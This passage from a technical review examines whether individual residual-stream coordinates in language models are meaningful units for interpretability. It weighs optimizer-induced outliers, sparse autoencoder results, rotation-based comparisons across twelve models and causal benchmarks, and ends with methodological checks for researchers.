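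The reported outliers are also in the wrong place to answer the question about the residual stream. They occur in the output of the first linear layer of a feed-forward block, just before the nonlinearity, where the coordinates correspond to hidden units and the architecture singles them out whatever the optimizer. Even so, the result fits Caples and Neuhaus's guess that alignment already in the weights would survive a switch from Adam to SGD, which, like Muon, treats all directions alike.

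*S2D* instead reduces the size of the large values. Ordinary weight decay penalizes the sum of a matrix's squared singular values. The new penalty grows with their cubes and applies only to the top one to three singular values of layers where those values produce nearly all of the largest activation. Fine-tuning with this penalty lowered the largest activation in the ninth layer from 1166.2 to 614.7. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, stayed at 85.0% without quantization and rose from 65.6% to 73.0% with 4-bit quantization. Because the penalty uses only singular values, it can shrink a spike but does not tend to turn it away from the axis.

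The evidence that outliers grow with longer AdamW training is weaker. *S2D* compares three image encoders with the same architecture, CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, each trained more extensively than the last. The largest singular value of the fifth layer's weights is 3.06 in CLIP, 4.86 in SigLIP and 10.8 in SigLIP2. But the models also differ in their training data and objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training length. It also includes no model trained from scratch with another optimizer.

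In the second paper, *Advancing Model Refinement*, Sander, Jalaian and Dasari (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to imitate a larger one, training only a small low-rank correction to each weight matrix. They reported that the models trained with Muon lost less accuracy under 4-bit quantization than those trained with Adam on six of eight benchmarks. They have since withdrawn the comparison in a correction notice, because the training software had silently replaced the chosen optimizer with its default, AdamW, and both groups of models had been trained with it.

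The remaining figures are useful as a measure of noise. Average activation kurtosis was between 148 and 161 in all the models, and the supposed Muon and Adam versions differed by at most 2.6. Repeated quantizations of the same model changed its benchmark scores by up to several points, more than most of the differences the paper had attributed to the optimizer. A corrected experiment would probably still show little effect on kurtosis, because a low-rank update leaves most of the pre-trained weights, and the outliers that Adam built into them, unchanged.

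## Do the outliers make residual coordinates meaningful units for interpretability?

A spike on one coordinate damages quantization whether or not that coordinate represents anything, so the outliers can't establish that coordinates are meaningful units. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the numbers inside a model represent, need to know whether a single coordinate reveals anything that a random direction in the same space would not. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 12 language models. Coordinates matched other models, brain recordings and linguistic properties slightly better than random directions did, but much worse than the best directions available.

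### Three claims behind one phrase

Researchers use "no privileged basis" for at least three claims:

- The architecture can compute the same function in any rotated coordinates.
- Training does not favor the coordinate axes over other directions.
- Single coordinates do not correspond to concepts, such as a grammatical category or a topic.

Outliers caused by the optimizer refute only the claim that training favors no particular basis. Rotating a whole model still leaves its function unchanged, which is why Elhage and colleagues could rotate a trained model with almost no effect on its loss.

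The outliers don't settle whether each coordinate holds one concept. In the earlier example of a vector with one entry of 50 among 1280, the high kurtosis comes from that entry alone, so it isn't evidence about the other 1279 coordinates. Real models also have few outliers. Sun and colleagues counted 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B, or 0.24% of its 4096 coordinates. A kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule out coordinates that each hold one concept, either.

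In their 2023 abstract, Elhage and colleagues treat two of the claims as one. They describe arbitrary axes as "no more likely to encode information than random directions" and call this false in practice. But their experiments measured where the large values lie, which tests the claim about training. A large value need not carry much information. A coordinate that equals 50 on every token cannot help distinguish one token from another.

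De Varda and colleagues further divide the claim about concepts by distinguishing two ways an axis can be special. The same pattern of responses can recur along single axes of independently trained systems, which one can check without knowing what the pattern means. An axis can also match an interpretable property, such as number agreement or sentiment. An axis can meet one of these criteria without the other, and an outlier axis need not meet either.

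### Do the outlier coordinates carry information?

Because the same channels are outliers regardless of the input, Kaul and colleagues hypothesize that these channels are an artifact of the optimizer and do not correspond to any meaningful feature of the text. They support this with plots of hidden states for different inputs but do not test what the channels encode.

An outlier's fixed position does not imply a fixed value. A coordinate could be near 50 on every token and still vary between 45 and 55 in a way that later layers use. The ablations described at the start suggest that something like this happens. Replacing one model's dominant coordinate with its average over the tokens still raised perplexity by about 8%, while deleting seven random coordinates from a different model raised it by only 0.1%. The dominant coordinate's variation thus seems to have mattered more than an ordinary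 coordinate's, whereas for massive activations only the constant part mattered.

In contrast to Kaul and colleagues, Caples and Neuhaus say in their 2024 post that they have some early evidence that learned features align with the outlier channels. They didn't publish that evidence, and they list testing the alignment with sparse autoencoders as an idea for future work.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activation vectors as combinations of a few directions from a large, learned dictionary. The motivation is superposition, the hypothesis that models represent more features than they have coordinates by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained on the residual stream, an activation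 vector x becomes

$$c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat x = M^\top c = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

where the dictionary directions fᵢ are the rows of M, each of length 1. Training minimizes the squared error between x and x̂, plus a penalty on the sum of the activations cᵢ, which keeps most of them at zero.

Cunningham and colleagues found an aligned feature while looking for features that respond to apostrophes. The feature most active on the last apostrophe of their test sentence was what they call an outlier dimension feature.

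We should expect such features even if the outlier means nothing. In the example with one entry of 50, that entry contributes 2500 of a total squared length of about 3779, or 66%, so an autoencoder that ignored it would have a very large reconstruction error. The formula for x̂ has no constant term that could represent a fixed value, so the dictionary needs at least one direction close to the outlier's axis.

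A second reason for caution is that the autoencoders could acquire some alignment with the axes from their own training. Cunningham and colleagues trained them with Adam, which scales every entry of M separately, and the columns of M correspond to the stream's coordinates. One could control for this by randomly rotating the activations before training the autoencoder, then rotating the learned directions back. If they still lined up with the axes, the alignment would have to come from the language model.

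A proper measurement would also cover the whole dictionary, reporting how the features' largest entries are distributed and counting the outlier coordinates separately. At a width of 512, the largest entry of a random unit vector is typically about 0.14, so a feature with an entry of 0.5 would clearly stand out. No published study seems to have made this measurement, so the claim that learned features align with the axes still rests on an unpublished remark and isolated examples.

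### Scoring coordinates against random directions

Cunningham and colleagues did compare ordinary coordinates with other directions, mainly in Pythia-70M, which has a width of 512. They scored 150 directions of each kind with an automated procedure:

1. Run the model on fragments of 64 tokens and record how strongly the direction responds to each token.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the strongest responses and ask it to describe what the direction responds to.
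3. Have GPT-3.5 use the description to predict the responses on five other strong fragments and five random ones.
4. Take the correlation between predicted and actual responses as the direction's score.

In the early layers, dictionary features scored far higher than coordinates, random directions and principal components, but this advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 the features were comparable to directions found by independent component analysis, an older method that looks for directions with non-Gaussian values, and in the final layer they were hardly better than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues report that they did not find the coordinates any more interpretable than random directions.

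Their one worked example fits this. A dictionary feature responded almost only to apostrophes. The coordinate that best represented apostrophes responded strongly to many of them, but its middle and lower values also occurred on a variety of other tokens. That coordinate was only the tenth most important for the dictionary feature, which read from many coordinates at once.

The test was too imprecise to rule out a small difference between the average scores of coordinates and random directions. The five scores that Cunningham and colleagues print for individual dictionary features range from −0.11 to 0.57, with a standard deviation of about 0.28. If scores for coordinates and random directions vary as much, the difference between two averages of 150 scores has a standard error of about 0.03, so the study could easily miss a gap of less than 0.06.

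The procedure may also have excluded some outliers. For coordinates and random directions, Cunningham and colleagues replaced negative responses with zeros, and they skipped directions that barely vary. Dettmers and colleagues had found that almost every outlier coordinate keeps the same sign, so one that is always negative would be zero on every token and be skipped. The result is therefore more about ordinary coordinates than about outliers.

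Cunningham and colleagues also attribute the preference for the axes to Adam saving gradients with finite precision, and credit Elhage and colleagues with this view. That combines two explanations, Adam and finite precision, that the 2023 experiments had separated.

### Coordinates in twelve language models

The study by de Varda and colleagues is more sensitive because it compares each model's activations with rotated copies of them. It covers 12 models with up to about 3 billion parameters, from six families (GPT-2, LLaMA-3.2, Gemma-3, Qwen-3, Pythia and Mamba). Mamba is not a transformer, but it has a residual stream.

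For each target, the procedure finds the single coordinate whose values over a set of sentences correlate most strongly with the target, positively or negatively, then measures that correlation on held-out sentences. It repeats these steps after each of 10 random rotations of the activations. Finally, it uses gradient descent to search for the rotation whose axes best match the targets. The original axes would score the same as the randomly rotated ones if coordinates were arbitrary, and as high as the best rotation if they corresponded perfectly to the targets.

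De Varda and colleagues used three kinds of targets. The first was the coordinates of another language model processing the same 627 sentences. The second was functional MRI recordings from the language areas of people reading those sentences. The third was a set of linguistic properties: whether an invented word has the right ending, whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a word names the right category, and how people rate words for sensory and emotional qualities.

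| Target | Original coordinates | Random rotation | Difference | Models (or pairs) where the original scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain activity, first experiment | 0.065 | 0.054 | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain activity, second experiment | 0.071 | 0.052 | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Endings of invented words | – | – | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
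| Grammaticality | – | – | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Word categories | – | – | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Sensory ratings | – | – | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Emotional ratings | – | – | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The text gives only the differences for the linguistic properties. In every comparison, the best rotation scored higher than the original coordinates for all 12 models. The margin was wide in the comparisons with other models and linguistic properties, and smaller in the comparison with brain data. De Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical".

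The effect is consistent but small. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of the variance in the target, and one of 0.25 for about 6%. De Varda and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0005 for several comparisons, which is the smallest that a two-sided test of this type can give for 12 models. It reflects the agreement between models rather than the size of the difference. The models are also not fully independent, since four are sizes of GPT-2 and every pair in the first row includes the same Pythia model.

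The gap between the original axes and the best rotation shows that most of the information about these linguistic properties lies along directions that don't align with individual axes. For a single property, the best rotation only has to turn one axis towards the direction that predicts it. A high score therefore means that the property is present along *some* direction, which a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also finds. One shared rotation scored about as well on all the linguistic tasks as a separate rotation for each, which is not surprising because the tasks involve only 23 target variables and the streams have at least 768 coordinates.

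### Can the outliers explain the small advantage?

An outlier coordinate can lower the score of the rotated axes even if no coordinate is meaningful. Suppose one of 1280 coordinates varies between sentences with a standard deviation of 50, the others have a standard deviation of 1, and all vary independently. Suppose also that a property lies along a random direction in the space of the other 1279. The best original coordinate then has a correlation of about 0.097 with the property, because some entries of a random direction are larger than others. A random rotation mixes the outlier's variation into every axis as noise, which lowers the best correlation to about 0.085.

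This is a drop of 12%, compared with 8% for the language models in the table. If the outlier's standard deviation is 10, the drop is only about 3%, so the importance of the effect depends on how much the outliers vary between sentences.

De Varda and colleagues excluded the first token, and the last one where it was punctuation or a special token, because these had activations orders of magnitude larger than the others and inflated the results. That removes most massive activations but not the outlier dimensions, which are large on ordinary tokens. Their main text describes rescaling each coordinate, but only for a separate analysis. Repeating the matching without the few most variable coordinates would show how much of the advantage comes from the others.

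In the separate analysis, De Varda and colleagues tested how many coordinates are needed to read a property. They fitted a linear predictor for each property and computed the kurtosis of its weights, which is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest. In all 12 models, the weights were more concentrated in the original coordinates than after random rotations. De Varda and colleagues conclude that a model reads these properties from a small subset of its units. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that a researcher's predictor can rely on fewer coordinates in the original basis, because it did not examine the weights that the model's own layers use to read the stream.

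The advantage of the original axes also grows during training. De Varda and colleagues matched pairs of Pythia models that differed only in random seed and data order, at five model sizes and 29 checkpoints. The average difference between original and rotated axes was 0.003 before training, not significantly above zero, and 0.014 at the end. Most of the increase came after about step 30,000 of 143,000.

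McClendon and colleagues found that the coordinates with the largest massive activations in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model were already in place by about step 4000. The different timing suggests that the two phenomena are at least partly separate, but the evidence is weak because those coordinates' share of the vector kept growing until the end of training.

The procedure can match any coordinate of one model to any coordinate of the other, so it works on two seeds even though different seeds produce outliers at different coordinates.

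De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may be one source of this recurrence. The hidden units of a feed-forward block do have special axes, and some theoretical work argues that networks trained on the same hard task should develop similar hidden units. If Adam's separate scaling causes a stream coordinate to get most of its input from a few hidden units, the coordinate would respond to the same things as they do. The second layer of LLaMA2-7B contains an extreme version of this, in which a few very large weights each connect one hidden unit to one coordinate.

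The explanation is plausible but untested. The study doesn't compare optimizers, so it can't show that the advantage would disappear without Adam. The equivariance argument implies that, where its conditions hold, the original axes should have no advantage over random ones on any target, averaged over training runs.

### Do coordinates work as handles on a model's behavior?

A coordinate may correlate with a property that the model does not use there. Causal tests avoid this problem by changing the activations and checking whether the model's answer changes as predicted. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with such a test. A method proposes certain features of a hidden vector as representing a variable, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. The benchmark runs the model on a second prompt, in which the answers may be in a different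 order, and copies the values of those features from that run into the run on the first prompt. If the features represent the variable, the model's answer should change accordingly.

Across the benchmark's tasks, which range from two-digit arithmetic to school science questions, autoencoder features did no better than the standard coordinates of the hidden vector. The best method was distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to learn the directions to change.

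This is a poor result for sparse autoencoders rather than a good one for coordinates. Methods in the benchmark can select several features at once, and a large enough set of coordinates spans every direction, so a set can work even if none of its members means anything alone. The success of the supervised method is consistent with the large gap that de Varda and colleagues found between the original axes and the best rotation. *MIB* and the study by Cunningham and colleagues also measure different things, since a feature may be easy to describe and still be a poor way to change the model's answer.

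The best unit for interpretability may not be a linear direction either. In the follow-up competition, reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), methods that used nonlinear functions in training substantially improved results on this part of the benchmark.

### Privileged directions that are not axes

Two lines of work from 2026 use the word "privileged" for directions that carry particular content. Their findings do not depend on the coordinate axes, so they are not further evidence about coordinates.

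Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, searched several of Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, for internal representations of concepts that the model could put into words. For each layer they computed J, the average effect, over a thousand prompts, of a small change in the stream vector on the final layer's vector at the same and all later tokens. Multiplying J by the unembedding matrix gives one direction for each vocabulary token. Pushing the stream along the direction for "lemon" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "lemon" now or later. The J-space part of an activation is a sparse combination of up to about 25 of these directions.

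To test whether this part is special, they asked the model to talk about a concept, recorded the stream vector just before the response began, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split the result into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance. In one experiment, they asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and swapped its concept for another before the model named it. Swapping along the J-space parts brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping along the remainder, scaled to the same size.

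These directions rotate with the model. If we rotate the stream by R, the unembedding matrix W_U becomes W_U Rᵀ and J becomes RJRᵀ, so the product that defines the directions becomes

$$W_U R^\top R\,J R^\top = (W_U J)\,R^\top$$

If we ignore the normalization before the unembedding, rotating the residual stream by R turns each direction v into Rv, and the inner product of Rv with the rotated activation equals that of v with the original activation. A model with a J-space therefore has an equivalent J-space after any rotation, so the existence of a J-space is not evidence for or against special coordinates.

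In a LessWrong post of August 2026, Guda contrasts this result with the fixed axes of Elhage and colleagues and proposes a third structure. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), a preprint, gives the full analysis. Guda removes the component of the residual vector along the unembedding row for the token the model is about to predict, then sorts what remains by how much it varies between prompts. The most variable part, D, had an effective dimension of only about 4 on a set of short questions, in models with widths from 2,880 to 8,192. The next most variable part is S.

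To test whether the ordering matters, Guda scrambled each part during text generation in ten models. Scrambling D changed the first generated token for 64% of prompts and often changed the kind of response, for example from continuing a story to commenting on it. Scrambling S first changed the output after five or six tokens on average, and the kind of response mostly stayed the same. Scrambling 12 randomly chosen directions first changed the output after about 23 tokens.

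D has the most variance by construction, so scrambling it probably changes the activation more than scrambling S or random directions does. The control matched the number of directions but not the size of the change, and Guda acknowledges that it is not a clean comparison. Larger changes may simply have earlier effects, which could explain part of the results.

The prediction direction lies at 84 to 87 degrees to the main axes of variation, another result Guda finds striking. But at a width of 4096, a random direction makes an angle of about 89 degrees with any given axis, so the prediction direction is, if anything, slightly closer to those axes than a random direction would be.

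Guda's ordering also rotates with the model, since the method uses only the unembedding matrix and variances along directions. D could still overlap with the outliers, because an outlier coordinate that varies a lot between prompts will be among the directions with the most variance. The post doesn't measure this overlap.

| Work | What is "privileged" | What happens to it when the whole model is rotated |
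|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | coordinate axes, as the place where large values appear | the large values leave the axes |
| de Varda and colleagues | coordinate axes, as better matches for other systems and for concepts | the advantage over random axes disappears |
| Gurnee and colleagues | directions for concepts that the model can put into words | they rotate with the model |
| Guda | an ordering of directions by variance, after removing the prediction direction | it rotates with the model |

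Guda asks what evidence researchers should require before they call a structure privileged. For coordinates, they can set a precise requirement that a statistic change when we rotate the activations. Whether a structure affects the model's behavior is a separate question, and a direction can affect behavior without being close to a coordinate axis.

### Checks before reading a single coordinate

A researcher who finds that coordinate 17 responds to legal terms should first repeat the whole search on randomly rotated activations, because searching many coordinates produces strong matches by chance. With 100 sentences and 1280 unrelated coordinates, the best correlation with any property will typically be about 0.34. Testing the matches on new sentences removes this effect, and the rotated activations then show how well a random direction does. Only the difference between the original and rotated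 results is evidence about the coordinate. Common methods for comparing models with each other or with brain data can't detect this difference because they use distances between activations, which rotation leaves unchanged.

Outliers need separate treatment because the first token and the delimiters can dominate averages over tokens, and a few coordinates can dominate distances, principal components and autoencoder losses. Repeating an analysis without these tokens and coordinates shows whether a finding holds for the stream in general or depends on them.

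Experiments that delete a coordinate should replace it with its average, not with zero. Setting it to zero also removes its constant part, and a researcher might take the resulting damage as evidence that the coordinate stores something essential about the text.

A coordinate's raw size is also a poor guide to its influence, because the learned gains in the normalization layers tend to be small for outlier coordinates.

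The answer may also depend on how the model was trained. Nearly all the evidence about single coordinates comes from a few families of public models, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with rotated axes on models that differ only in their optimizer. For a model with single-scale normalization trained with SGD or the full Outlier-Safe recipe, the equivariance argument implies that coordinates are only as meaningful as random directions. A model trained with Muon but with one gain per coordinate still has privileged axes, so they could partly align with concepts. A model pretrained with Adam and then fine-tuned with Muon probably keeps whatever alignment Adam gave it.

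A finding about coordinate 17 in an Adam-trained model therefore may not have a counterpart in a model trained another way, even if both represent the same concept equally well. Methods that look for directions should transfer better if they treat all directions alike. dmis-lab released six ablation models whose outliers range from extreme to absent. Applying the linguistic tests of de Varda and colleagues to all six would show whether the small advantage of the original axes disappears along with the outliers.
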